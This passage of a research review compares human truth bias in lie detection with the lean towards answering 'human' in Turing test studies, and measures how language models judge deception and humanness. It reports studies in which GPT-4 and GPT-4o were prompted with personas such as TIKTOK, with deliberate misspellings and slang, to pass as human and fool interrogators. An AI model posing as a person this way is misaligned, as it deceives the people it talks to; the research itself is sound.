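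Social expectations may affect who gets the benefit of the doubt. *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others* (Markowitz, Serota and Levine, 2024) found that most of the 116,914 Americans in its data felt trusted. Men, members of minorities, and people with less education or income were less likely to feel trusted. This would make sense if listeners' expectations of a group affect how readily they believe its members, as Street's account allows. But people can be wrong about whether others trust them, and some groups may more often be in situations that arouse suspicion.

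### Does understanding require believing?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a much stronger default than Levine's. He agreed with Spinoza that understanding a statement already involves accepting it. The common-sense view, which Gilbert associated with Descartes, is that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. On Gilbert's account, people believe everything for a moment, then assess it and reject it if it fails, so anyone too busy or distracted to finish assessing a statement is left believing it.

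In 1990, Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested whether people accept a statement before judging whether it is true. Participants read supposed translations of words from the Hopi language, and after each one a signal told them whether it was true or false. On some trials they also had to press a button when a tone sounded, which distracted them while they were taking in the signal. These interruptions made them more likely to later remember false statements as true, but not to remember true statements as false. If people had held each statement in mind without accepting it, the interruptions should have caused both kinds of mistake.

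The main objection is that participants knew nothing about the words and had no reason to doubt any translation. Street cites Nadarevic and Erdfelder's suggestion that the effect occurs only with statements like these, which tell people little and cannot be compared with anything they know. In other experiments Street cites, people disbelieved statements as quickly and easily as they believed them. Gilbert's account also implies that a demanding second task would make suspicious people more credulous, because it leaves them less capacity to reject what they hear. When Millar and Millar tested this in 1997, suspicious judges with a demanding task gave slightly more "lie" verdicts than those with an easy one, a difference that could be due to chance.

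Even if Gilbert is right that people at first believe whatever they understand, this may not explain truth bias. A judge in a typical lie-detection study hears the whole message and answers without interruption, which leaves plenty of time to reject a statement. The account would have to add that judges often don't go on to reconsider what they first believed. It also concerns belief in what a statement says, which is different from belief in the speaker's sincerity. A listener can reject a claim without suspecting a lie, because the speaker may be honestly mistaken.

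Levine acknowledges Gilbert's influence, but truth-default theory does not depend on Gilbert's stronger claim that people cannot understand a statement without believing it. It requires only that people usually do not think of deception until something prompts them to.

### The tormented liar

In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo argue that people lean towards belief because they have a double standard about lying. People usually have a practical reason for their own lies and excuse them easily, but they moralise about other people's lies and imagine a liar as someone anxious and ashamed who fidgets and avoids eye contact. Judges compare speakers with this image. Most liars in experiments are telling small lies that do not trouble them, so they do not fit the image and judges believe them.

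This idea can explain why people who badly want to be believed look less honest even when they are telling the truth. They are afraid they won't be believed, and the fear looks like guilt. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, judges who could see but not hear people called 54 percent of them honest when they had no special motivation and 47 percent when they did. Motivation made no detectable difference when judges could only hear the speaker. Both results make sense if people imagine a liar mainly as someone who looks guilty.

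The survey of 58 countries found that people hold such a belief about eye contact. But *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reports that liars and truth tellers differed in eye contact by only 0.01 standard deviations across 32 studies. Nervousness is a slightly better sign, with a difference of 0.27 standard deviations across 16 studies. The stereotype of the nervous liar therefore has some truth, but most liars do not look nervous enough to stand out.

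It is less certain whether the stereotype produces the verdicts. Bond and DePaulo do not regard their review as a test of the double standard, and say the idea is too obvious to need one. It may well be obvious that people judge others' lies more harshly than their own, but it is much less clear that this makes them believe liars. Hartwig and Bond also found that eye contact has little influence on whom judges believe.

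Transcripts are another problem for the double standard explanation. It implies that people should believe transcripts more readily than video with sound, because readers cannot see anyone fidget. In the few direct comparisons, people believed transcripts less readily. Readers must be using something other than visible torment, and the double standard does not explain what.

### The cost of an accusation

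Bond and DePaulo also suggest that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because this implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious charge. In a 1968 study, college students rated 555 personality traits and put being a liar last. A judge who is in doubt can avoid the insult by answering "honest", even without believing the speaker.

The best evidence comes from judges who talked to the sender. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, these judges called 65 percent of messages honest, compared with 56 percent for judges who only watched the sender talk to someone else. The first figure comes from 13 groups of judges, and it falls to 62 percent when adjusted for other differences between the studies. Five studies that compared the two situations directly also found that people were more inclined to believe someone they were talking to.

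Conversation could have this effect for other reasons. A person who has to keep a conversation going has less attention for doubts, and may also come to like the other speaker. So none of these comparisons shows that fear of giving offence is responsible. A better test would vary only whether the speaker learns the verdict.

The consequences of accusing someone also cannot explain most of the usual lean towards belief. In the typical experiment, judges watch a recording of a stranger who will never find out what they answered, and they still call more than half of the messages honest. Politeness may add several points to the lean when people meet face to face.

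Reluctance to voice doubt may matter more in daily life, where nobody has to say whether they think someone is lying. Bond and DePaulo note that social norms discourage open scepticism, and that experimenters remove this obstacle by demanding an answer. Someone who doesn't challenge a doubtful story at dinner may believe it, or may only want to keep the evening pleasant. Counting how often people challenge lies would therefore overstate how often they believe them.

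### Investigators who lean towards "lie"

Some people lean towards disbelief. Street cites research in which police officers expected most people to lie to them, and a 2002 study by Meissner and Kassin in which officers were biased towards judging statements deceptive. Street and colleagues add that training can shift people from leaning towards "honest" to leaning towards "lie".

This is not true of everyone whose work involves deception, since the experts in the 2006 review still leaned slightly towards belief. But they included auditors and psychiatrists as well as police officers, and a minority of them could still have leaned towards disbelief.

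Street's account most easily explains such a minority. Officers expect lies and the cues are weak, so they guess "lie". That guess will often be right if most of the people they interview do lie, but officers who have overestimated how many do will often be wrong.

In Levine's theory, a police interview is full of triggers because a suspect has an obvious motive to lie. This explains why officers stop presuming honesty, but not why they judge most statements to be lies, since a listener who finds too little evidence of lying should return to belief. Levine would need to add that officers treat weak evidence as sufficient, perhaps because their training encourages them to rely on demeanour. Gilbert's account has a similar gap. It allows for officers rejecting statements they had at first accepted, but does not explain why they would reject more than half of them.

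Bond and DePaulo point out that student judges often watch students from their own university and may make the same excuses for them as for themselves. Experts rarely judge their peers, so they have less reason to be generous. Suspects in an interview room are also likely to look anxious, whether or not they are guilty, and to fit the stereotype of the tormented liar.

Officers risk less socially when they accuse someone, because doubting people is part of their job. That alone would only make them neutral. To lean towards "lie", they would also need a reason to avoid believing a liar, such as the risk of letting a guilty person go. An officer who thought this worse than doubting an innocent person could lean towards "lie" without expecting most suspects to lie.

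## What people decide when they read a Turing test transcript

In two experiments, displaced judges, who read Turing test transcripts without taking part, leaned towards "human" about as much as judges of lies lean towards "honest". The experiments had different results on whether these readers could tell people from AI systems at all. In the second, which was better designed, they could, but not well.

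### The original conversations

The first experiment took its transcripts from a public online game that Jones and Bergen describe in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Volunteers found the game through social media and questioned one witness at a time for up to five minutes. Each witness was a person, ELIZA, or a language model with one of many prompts. The most successful persona prompt told GPT-4 to be young and sassy, to type mostly in lower case and to misspell words. With that prompt, GPT-4 passed in 49.7 percent of 855 games, compared with 66 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA.

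The players were unpaid, and some human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun. When few people were online, a player could meet one AI after another and start to expect them. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 games for this reason but still noticed a general bias towards "AI" verdicts. They suggest that players assumed few humans were online, or hated the idea of being fooled.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported a more controlled version. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and randomly assigned each person to be a human witness or to question one kind of witness. Each person played only once, which gave about 100 games for each kind of witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 percent, ELIZA in 22 percent and actual people in 67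 percent. They were no better than chance at recognising GPT-4 as a machine, although they judged people to be human more often.

Judges took a third of the people for machines. Jones and Bergen think this reflects rising expectations of AI. When chatbots are poor, any sensible answer must come from a person, but once people believe a machine could have written it, they start to suspect that real people are machines.

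Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published this test under the same title, along with a repeat on undergraduates. In the repeat, GPT-4o with the same persona prompt passed 77 percent of the time, and people passed 71 percent. The second displaced experiment used the conversations from this repeat as its transcripts.

Newer systems are judged human more often. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators who talked to a person and an AI at the same time chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Because the interrogators had to choose one of the two, the test cannot show whether people are biased toward judging a conversation partner human.

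### The first displaced experiment

Rathi and colleagues selected 500 transcripts from the public game, half of them with human witnesses. Each of 109 students was given 50 transcripts and decided whether each witness was a person or an AI. This produced about 5,450 verdicts, or about 11 per transcript.

The students were right 48.6 percent of the time, while the original interrogators had been right 64.8 percent of the time. The students accepted 58.2 percent of the human witnesses as human, but accepted the best GPT-4 witness 78 percent of the time. They still recognised ELIZA as a machine 85 percent of the time.

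A score of 48.6 percent is slightly worse than chance, but the difference is too small to mean much. If all 5,450 verdicts were independent guesses, the score would fall at least this far from 50 percent about one time in 25. The verdicts were not independent, because the same students and transcripts appeared repeatedly, so chance could easily produce a larger difference.

The 16-point gap between readers and interrogators is much larger, but some of it could come from differences in practice or background rather than from the benefit of asking the questions oneself. The interrogators were internet users who had chosen to play a Turing test game. They learned the witness's identity after every round, and Jones and Bergen found that players became more accurate the more games they played. The readers were students at one university who lacked this practice.

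Another problem is that Rathi and colleagues balanced the sample of transcripts partly by the interrogators' verdicts, so it was not a random selection of games. A conversation that misled its interrogator will probably mislead readers too, so a sample with more such conversations than usual would be harder to judge. The interrogators' score on the sample would also depend partly on how the experimenters picked it.

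Readers and interrogators gave the same verdict on a transcript only 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if both had tossed coins. If the readers had merely lacked a few of the interrogators' clues, the two groups would probably have agreed more often.

### The replication

In *Judging the Judges*, a 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society, Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment with readers and interrogators from the same student population. The 111 undergraduates who served as interrogators and human witnesses played 616 games, 221 with human witnesses and 395 with AI witnesses. Another 50 students each judged 50 randomly chosen transcripts, for a total of 2,500 verdicts, about four per game.

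The researchers also kept the timing similar for both groups by running half of the interactive games, then half of the reading sessions, then the rest of the games and the rest of the reading. Anything new that students learned about chatbots during the term would therefore have affected both groups.

| | Interactive judges | Displaced judges |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct overall | 64 | 60 |
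| Percent correct on human witnesses | 71 | 73 |
| Percent correct on AI witnesses | 60 | 53 |

The four-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This replication weakens the first experiment's main finding, that people judge much worse when they only read the conversation. Most of that gap disappeared once both groups came from the same population.

Displacement may still have a small effect. The plausible range for the true difference, calculated from the test statistic that Rathi and colleagues report, runs from about 5 points in the readers' favour to 12 points in the interrogators' favour. The 16-point difference in the first experiment falls outside that range.

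Rathi and colleagues had expected interrogators to do better, partly because people may pay more attention to a conversation when they take part in it. They offer two explanations for the small difference. Students from the same university may have similar ideas about how people and machines talk, so the interrogators may already have asked what the readers would have asked. Or the interrogators may not have known which questions would expose a machine, and so gained little from being able to choose the questions.

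The two-party test supports the second explanation. Small talk was the most common approach, used by 36 percent of interrogators. Jones and Bergen found higher accuracy in games where the interrogator asked about logic or maths (78 percent) or about human experiences (75 percent). They warn that this is only a correlation. Still, it fits with the work on lie detection, in which interviewers did very well with questions they had planned around a known kind of misconduct, whereas small talk involves no such plan.

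Readers in the replication received no feedback, and they were no more accurate at the end of their 50 transcripts than at the beginning. Students who said they knew more about language models, or used them more, were not detectably more accurate either.

### Separating skill from lean

Both experiments report enough to calculate d' and c, with "human" as the signal. For the first experiment, the pass rate of the AI witnesses has to come from the other figures. Half of the transcripts had human witnesses, so the overall score of 48.6 percent is the average of the scores on people and on AI witnesses. The score on people was 58.2 percent, so the score on AI witnesses must have been 39.0 percent, and the readers accepted the other 61.0 percent as human. The formulas then give

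d' = z(0.582) − z(0.610) = 0.207 − 0.279 = −0.07

c = −(0.207 + 0.279) / 2 = −0.24

In the replication, the interactive judges accepted 71 percent of people and 40 percent of AI witnesses:

d' = z(0.71) − z(0.40) = 0.553 + 0.253 = 0.81

c = −(0.553 − 0.253) / 2 = −0.15

The displaced judges accepted 73 percent of people and 47 percent of AI witnesses:

d' = z(0.73) − z(0.47) = 0.613 + 0.075 = 0.69

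c = −(0.613 − 0.075) / 2 = −0.27

All three groups leaned towards "human". They differed much more in sensitivity than in this bias. Sensitivity was practically zero in the first experiment and 0.69 or more in the replication.

The judges' lean toward answering "human" barely reduced their accuracy. On an even mixture of people and AI witnesses, the readers in the replication would score 63.0 percent with their actual threshold and 63.5 percent with a neutral one. The gain would be even smaller for the interactive judges. Telling these students to be more suspicious would have made them catch more machines but also reject about as many additional people. The same trade-off applies to the typical judge of lies.

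The interrogators' lean is also uncertain. Even if all 616 games were independent, the margin of error would run from about −0.26 to −0.04. The readers seem to have leaned a little further towards "human" than the interrogators, but this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it reverses the pattern in lie detection, where people who talk to the sender are more inclined to believe them than people who only watch are. Interrogators in a Turing test have been told to find out whether the witness is a machine, so they can ask awkward questions without being rude.

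### One class, many machines

The figures for AI witnesses are averages over very different systems. In the replication, they combine ELIZA with GPT-4o under nine prompts. Rathi and colleagues used ELIZA and three of the GPT-4o prompts much more than the others. The TIKTOK prompt gave the model an informal persona with spelling mistakes, and SARDONIC gave it a sarcastic, moody one. MINIMAL gave it no persona and only told it to persuade the interrogator that it was human.

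The next table repeats the calculation for the displaced judges, taking each AI witness separately and keeping the 73 percent acceptance rate for people.

| AI witness | Percent accepted as human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 12 | 1.79 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, MINIMAL | 30 | 1.14 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SARDONIC | 64 | 0.25 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o, TIKTOK | 84 | −0.38 | −0.80 |

The same readers appear in every row, and they did not know which witness they were reading about, so they cannot have changed their threshold to suit it. Yet c ranges from a lean towards "AI" to a very strong lean towards "human". The overall value of −0.27 therefore depends on how often the experimenters used each witness. If they had used ELIZA more and TIKTOK less, the same readers would have appeared neutral. Dong and colleagues raised this problem about criteria calculated from a particular mix of examples.

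The pooled d' has the same weakness. A value of 0.69 suggests that readers could tell people from machines moderately well, but that does not describe how they did with any single AI witness in the table. Readers recognised ELIZA easily, had some success with SARDONIC, and accepted TIKTOK as human more often than they accepted people. The formulas also assume that the AI witnesses form one bell curve as wide as the human one, which is unlikely for a group that includes both ELIZA and TIKTOK.

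A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain the negative sensitivity for TIKTOK. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that such a bias moves the threshold for all texts alike and so cannot push sensitivity below zero. Readers must have found something in TIKTOK's messages more typical of a person than what people wrote.

### How much skill readers could have

Readers in the replication had a d' of 0.69, about three times the sensitivity of the typical judge of lies. Other experiments suggest that sensitivity depends heavily on what people read and which system wrote it.

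In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,800 people with short written explanations instead of conversations. Participants read a story involving, for example, irony or deception, then two explanations of it, one by a person and one by an AI. They had to pick out either the human's explanation or the AI's. When GPT-4 wrote the AI explanations, d' was 1.36 for people looking for the AI and 1.10 for people looking for the human. With GPT-5, the values fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

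The wording of the task made a surprisingly large difference, given that picking the human is logically the same as picking the AI when there is one of each. Perhaps people who are looking for a machine pay attention to more useful features. The criterion in this experiment only measures whether people favoured the first or the second answer, so it can't show whether they leaned towards "human".

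Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on features of the answers, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It distinguished human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 percent accuracy. The readers judged poorly despite having good evidence, whereas people who judge lies poorly mostly have only weak cues to use. But the AI in this study had no persona prompt designed to remove such evidence, and a chat with TIKTOK may contain much less of it.

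Readers can also distinguish human from AI chat messages well. Laubrock used short German messages written by students, and others written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same topics. For some of the AI messages, the models had a student's other messages as a style guide. In a separate experiment, people's judgements ranked a random human message as more human than a random AI message 82 percent of the time. These readers did better than those in either displaced experiment, even though they saw no conversation.

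### What ELIZA rules out

Researchers include ELIZA in these experiments to check whether judges take anything that answers them for a person. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum designed it to match patterns in what a user types and reply from templates, most famously as a psychotherapist. Many users credited it with understanding and empathy. Researchers now call this tendency to attribute mental states to simple programs the ELIZA effect.

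Readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 85 percent of the time in the first experiment and 88 percent in the second, so they were reading with some care and not answering "human" to everything.

ELIZA's pass rate also limits how much of the lean could come from judges answering "human" regardless of the transcript. Such automatic verdicts would have gone to ELIZA as often as to any other witness, so they cannot have made up more than 12 percent of all verdicts in the replication. In the other 88 percent, judges would have accepted 69 percent of people and 40 percent of AI witnesses as human, and c would be about −0.12 instead of −0.27. Automatic "human" verdicts could therefore account for at most about half of the lean.

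The true share is probably lower, because some judges had a reason for judging ELIZA human. Jones and Bergen report that some interrogators in the public game thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. ELIZA also lacked the wordiness and eagerness to help that people associate with chatbots. These interrogators were reasoning about what modern AI is like, which is nearly the opposite of assuming that everything has a mind.

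ELIZA is easy to recognize as a machine, however, so the MINIMAL witness, GPT-4o without a persona, is a better test. GPT-4o is fluent even without a persona, but readers judged this version human only 30 percent of the time, so fluency alone was usually not enough to persuade them.

Neither result rules out a subtler form of Watt's idea, in which people ascribe a mind to a witness once it shows some personality, as TIKTOK and SARDONIC both did. But readers also rejected 27 percent of the real people, so any general tendency to see minds is not strong enough to make them always recognise a real person.

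### What the judges went by

In both groups of the replication, judges had to explain each verdict, and Rathi and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations. Judges who answered "AI" complained of unnatural responses, a lack of personality or a witness who was trying too hard. Some also mentioned a strange tone or perfect grammar. Judges who answered "human" mostly wrote that the witness seemed like a plausible person, used an informal tone or had a convincing backstory.

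Judges who rely on these criteria can be certain and wrong. One judge was completely certain that a human witness was an AI, partly because of the question "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving". Another was just as certain that TIKTOK was a person because it used "texting language", which it had been prompted to use.

Interrogators in the two-party test gave similar reasons. Of their explanations, 43 percent concerned linguistic style and 24 percent social or emotional qualities, while only 10 percent concerned knowledge or reasoning. These percentages are rough, because two people sorted the explanations by hand and only about half of their labels matched on games they both sorted.

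People's explanations may also leave out what swayed them. In lie detection, most people say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact hardly affects their verdicts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, people's stated reasons matched the features that predicted their choices fairly well, and better than GPT-5's did. People who judge AI text may therefore understand their own habits better than people who judge lies.

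Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the two-party test, interrogators who were more confident in their verdict were more often right when the witness was ELIZA but more often wrong when the witness was human.

The readers in the replication agreed with one another more than with the witnesses' true identities. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.54 among the readers and 0.43 between readers and interrogators, who gave the same verdict 68 percent of the time. The same calculation gives only about 0.23 when it compares the readers' verdicts with the witnesses' true identities.

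Readers therefore seem to share an idea of how a person sounds, but this idea is only loosely related to whether the speaker is human. Similarly, in lie detection, the verdict depends more on how credible the sender seems than on who is judging. The poor agreement in the first experiment would make sense if students and users of a public game had different ideas of how a person sounds, although the unusual selection of transcripts could also have contributed.

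### The lean beside truth bias

When half the messages are lies, the typical judge calls 57 percent of all messages honest. The equivalent figure for the Turing test is the average of two rates: how often judges call people human and how often they call AI witnesses human.

| Judges | Percent "human" or "honest" on an even mixture | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, displaced | 60 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
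| Replication, interactive | 56 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Replication, displaced | 60 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Lie detection, Bond and DePaulo | 57 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A much larger public experiment gives almost the same value of c. In the online game Human or Not, which Jones and Bergen describe, players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They correctly identified 73 percent of the people and 60 percent of the bots, which gives a c of −0.18.

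The lean towards "human" does not appear in every study. In the public game that supplied the first experiment's transcripts, interrogators judged the 13 AI witnesses that Jones and Bergen list individually to be human in about 37 percent of games. They judged people to be human in 66 percent, so c is only −0.04. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of counselling sessions and marked 51 percent of the human therapists and 57 to 60 percent of the AI therapists as AI. That is a slight lean towards "AI" (c is about 0.12), though the experts hardly agreed with each other (kappa was 0.11).

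People who listened to recorded conversations in *Human or Machine?* leaned further toward answering "machine". They were right about 70 percent of the dialogues between two people and 84 percent of those between a person and a machine, so c is 0.22. They were not necessarily more suspicious. Speech systems may be easier to recognize, as ELIZA was, and a machine that is easy to recognize makes c positive even when the judge's threshold is the same.

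People also seem to lean towards "human" when they judge content other than conversation. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) leaned towards calling social media posts human-made. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts could answer that a person had written the text, an AI had written it, or a person had written it and an AI had edited it. Only about 10 percent of their answers were that an AI had written the whole abstract, but many readers suspected that an AI had helped.

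Readers of typed conversations lean modestly towards "human", and in the two displaced experiments this lean is similar in size to truth bias. The similarity is weak evidence of a common cause, because the same readers would have leaned more or less towards "human" with a different selection of chatbots.

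## What language models decide about lies and about humanness

Like people, language models favour one answer when they judge lies or humanness. People nearly always lean modestly towards "honest", but a model can lean strongly towards "honest" or towards "lie", depending on how the question is worded. When judging humanness, some models lean towards "human" much more than people do, and at least one leans strongly towards "AI".

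### Early models believed almost everything

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgements about whether messages were honest. People called 59 to 64 percent of the messages honest and were right 50 to 53 percent of the time. The models called 67 to 99 percent of them honest.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports a wide range of results for the models because the experimenters asked the question in three ways. When simply asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, the models answered "truth" 99 percent of the time and caught 1 percent of the lies. When the prompt mentioned possible deception, they still answered "truth" 97 percent of the time. When told that half of the messages were lies, they answered "truth" 67 percent of the time and caught 45 percent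 of the lies.

With that last prompt, d' was 0.64 and c was −0.45. The models could therefore tell lies from truths to some extent, and better than the typical human judge, whose d' is between 0.20 and 0.24. This ability barely showed with the first two prompts, because the models gave nearly the same answer every time.

Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 showed no suspicion of deception unless it was asked about honesty. Clare's participants seldom volunteered thoughts about honesty either. Both findings are weak evidence of a truth default, because neither people nor models mention everything that affects their answers.

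### One sentence in the prompt

Barkett and colleagues gave the same three prompts to newer models, using 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented on request. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each model called truthful.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt mentions deception | Prompt states that half are lies |
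|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 |

With the neutral prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned clearly towards "truthful" (c was about −0.50). When the prompt began by warning that the text might be deceptive or truthful, the model leaned about as far towards "deceptive" (c was 0.58), and its accuracy fell from 69.5 to 59.5 percent. The same warning had little effect on GPT-4.1.

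Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth bias, because the three reasoning models in the table averaged 59 percent "truthful" answers and the other three averaged 71 percent. They suggest that the intermediate steps interrupt an automatic tendency to believe. But in the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model answered "truthful" far more often than its counterpart. The averages also leave out o4-mini, another reasoning model, which caught only 7 percent of the invented reviews with the neutral prompt. Three pairs of models that differ in many other ways are too few to isolate the effect of reasoning.

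Another limitation is that the reviews have been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on them. Barkett and colleagues think any effect would be tiny. Such training could still raise a model's accuracy on these reviews without making it better at judging new ones.

### Suspicious of denials, trusting about friends

What speakers talk about can also reverse a model's tendency to judge them honest or lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. When speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7 percent of them honest and was right 57.7 percent of the time. When speakers denied having cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

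According to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, the model judged 85.8 percent of the lies and 19.5 percent of the truths correctly in one of the studies. Those rates give

d' = z(0.195) − z(0.142) = −0.86 + 1.07 = 0.21

c = −(−0.86 − 1.07) / 2 = 0.97

The sensitivity is about the same as that of a typical human judge of lies, but the bias is five times as large and in the opposite direction. The bias lowered accuracy most when the experimenters used a realistic share of cheaters. Accuracy then fell to 15.9 percent on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70 percent of the time.

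The experimenters gave the model different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, but these made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or its tendency to favor one verdict over the other. Higley reports over 19,000 "AI participants" in the studies. All of them were the same model, so the large number makes the results more precise but does not show that other models behave the same way.

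*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) then tested four models, including two from 2026. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 statements from five published collections. Each prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and half of the prompts also included passages from the theory's main papers. The models made 39,200 judgements in all.

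The theory in the prompt largely determined whether the models leaned toward calling statements true or false. Prompts based on truth-default theory led them to call 88.1 percent of the statements true. Prompts based on the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that can be checked, led them to call only 32.2 percent true. The supporting passages made little difference, so a short description of the theory was enough. Markowitz and Levine interpret the results to mean that the theories gave the models a rule for cases without good evidence but did not help them find such evidence.

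Across all seven theories, the models were right an average of 54.6 percent of the time and called 58.3 percent of the statements true, almost identical to Bond and DePaulo's figures for people. The resemblance means very little, because the models' averages combine instructions that made them lean toward "true" with instructions that made them lean toward "false", and a different choice of theories would have produced different averages.

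Comparing the theories by accuracy also requires care, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. A judge who called every statement true would have been right 59.4 percent of the time, more often than the models were with any theory. Truth-default theory came second with 57.9 percent because most of the statements were true. The models caught only 13 percent of the lies with it.

Like Gemini, the models tended to judge denials false. Given the principles of interpersonal deception theory and no extra passages, they called 92 percent of the hotel reviews true, although half were fake. With the same instructions, they called only 26 percent of one set of cheating denials true, although 84 percent were honest. A single threshold for believing people could produce both results only if the denials looked much more dishonest to the models than the fake reviews did.

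Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and the most inclined to answer "true". These results may be connected, because most of the statements were true.

### Facts mistaken for honesty

The reasons models give suggest that some confuse honesty with accuracy. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a claim and separately recorded whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim, even if the claim was correct. For example, camels store fat in their humps, but someone who thinks the humps hold water is being deceptive when they argue that the humps store fat.

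Four models, the largest of which was probably GPT-4o-mini, called most texts truthful in both English and German. Larger models did too. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, biased the models toward answering "deceptive" instead. Like the mention of deception in Barkett and colleagues' prompt, it reversed the bias without making the models reliably better at detecting lies.

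Velutharambath and colleagues sorted the explanations that one language model, Mistral, gave for its mistakes. When it missed a deceptive text, it often cited an honest tone, emotion, consistency or correct facts. When it wrongly judged an honest text deceptive, it most often said that the text misrepresented facts or science. Mistral therefore sometimes checked the facts when the prompt asked about the writer's sincerity. This differs from a person believing a liar, because the person has judged the liar's sincerity, though wrongly. However, the explanations may not describe how Mistral reached its verdicts. It also accepted some false claims about camels because the writers sounded confident.

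The texts may also contain too little evidence for any judge. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 programs built to classify statements as truthful or deceptive. The programs averaged 74.4 percent accuracy on an even mixture of the two, far better than people. Most of the general-purpose models above did worse, but o3 reached 74.5 percent on the hotel reviews when the prompt mentioned deception. Large language models did no better than simpler statistical methods once Loconte and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies.

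That 74.4 percent probably overstates how much evidence ordinary lies contain. Only about an eighth of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could clearly verify, and fewer than a quarter of the programs were tested on data from a separate source. A program can do well by learning the quirks of one collection, such as a difference in topic between its true and false statements. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect this happens often, because programs that did well on older collections scored near chance on theirs.

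### GPT-4 had the witnesses the wrong way round

In the first inverted Turing test, GPT-4 was often wrong but did not lean towards answering "human" or "AI". Rathi and colleagues gave it, one at a time, the 500 transcripts that their student readers had judged. They told it in the prompt that the investigator was always human and that the witness was sometimes human and sometimes an AI. GPT-4 was right 36.4 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4 percent.

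GPT-4 called 34.8 percent of the people human. Half of the transcripts had human witnesses, so an overall score of 36.4 percent means that it was right about 38.0 percent of the AI witnesses and called the other 62.0 percent human. This gives

d' = z(0.348) − z(0.620) = −0.391 − 0.305 = −0.70

c = −(−0.391 + 0.305) / 2 = 0.04

About 48 percent of GPT-4's verdicts were "human", so a bias toward that answer cannot explain its mistakes. Reversing every verdict would have given an accuracy of 63.6 percent, nearly as high as that of the people who had conducted the conversations. GPT-4 must therefore have detected real differences between people and machines but matched them to the wrong labels.

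It recognised ELIZA as a machine every time, as did GPT-3.5, but accepted the most successful GPT-4 witness as human 70.9 percent of the time. The two judges gave the same verdict on 69 percent of transcripts, but each agreed with the original interrogators on only 44 percent. The models apparently used similar criteria for what sounds human, and these differed from the interrogators' criteria.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate human text and may lack the finer distinctions needed to tell their own output from it. This would explain a score near 50 percent, but not one so far below it. To score that low, the judge must rely on at least one reversed cue, a feature it takes as human although machines show it more often.

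GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58 percent when it had access to earlier cases. The researchers gave it 50 transcripts in a row and kept each one available, along with GPT-4's verdict and reasons, but gave no feedback on whether the verdicts were correct. This arrangement, called in-context learning, was more like the students' task.

Seeing many transcripts together could have shown GPT-4 how much witnesses vary, or helped it notice a recurring persona. But it got only 29 of 50 verdicts right (58 percent), and even if the verdicts were independent, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44 to 72 percent. Rathi and colleagues also describe the result as almost identical to the students' accuracy of 58.2 percent, but that figure is how often the students correctly judged human witnesses to be human. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6 percent.

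### GPT-4o could tell them apart but kept answering "human"

The 2025 replication produced nearly the opposite result. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts from the replication, and it called 81 percent of the witnesses human. It was right about 92 percent of the people and 25 percent of the AI witnesses, so

d' = z(0.92) − z(0.75) = 1.405 − 0.674 = 0.73

c = −(1.405 + 0.674) / 2 = −1.04

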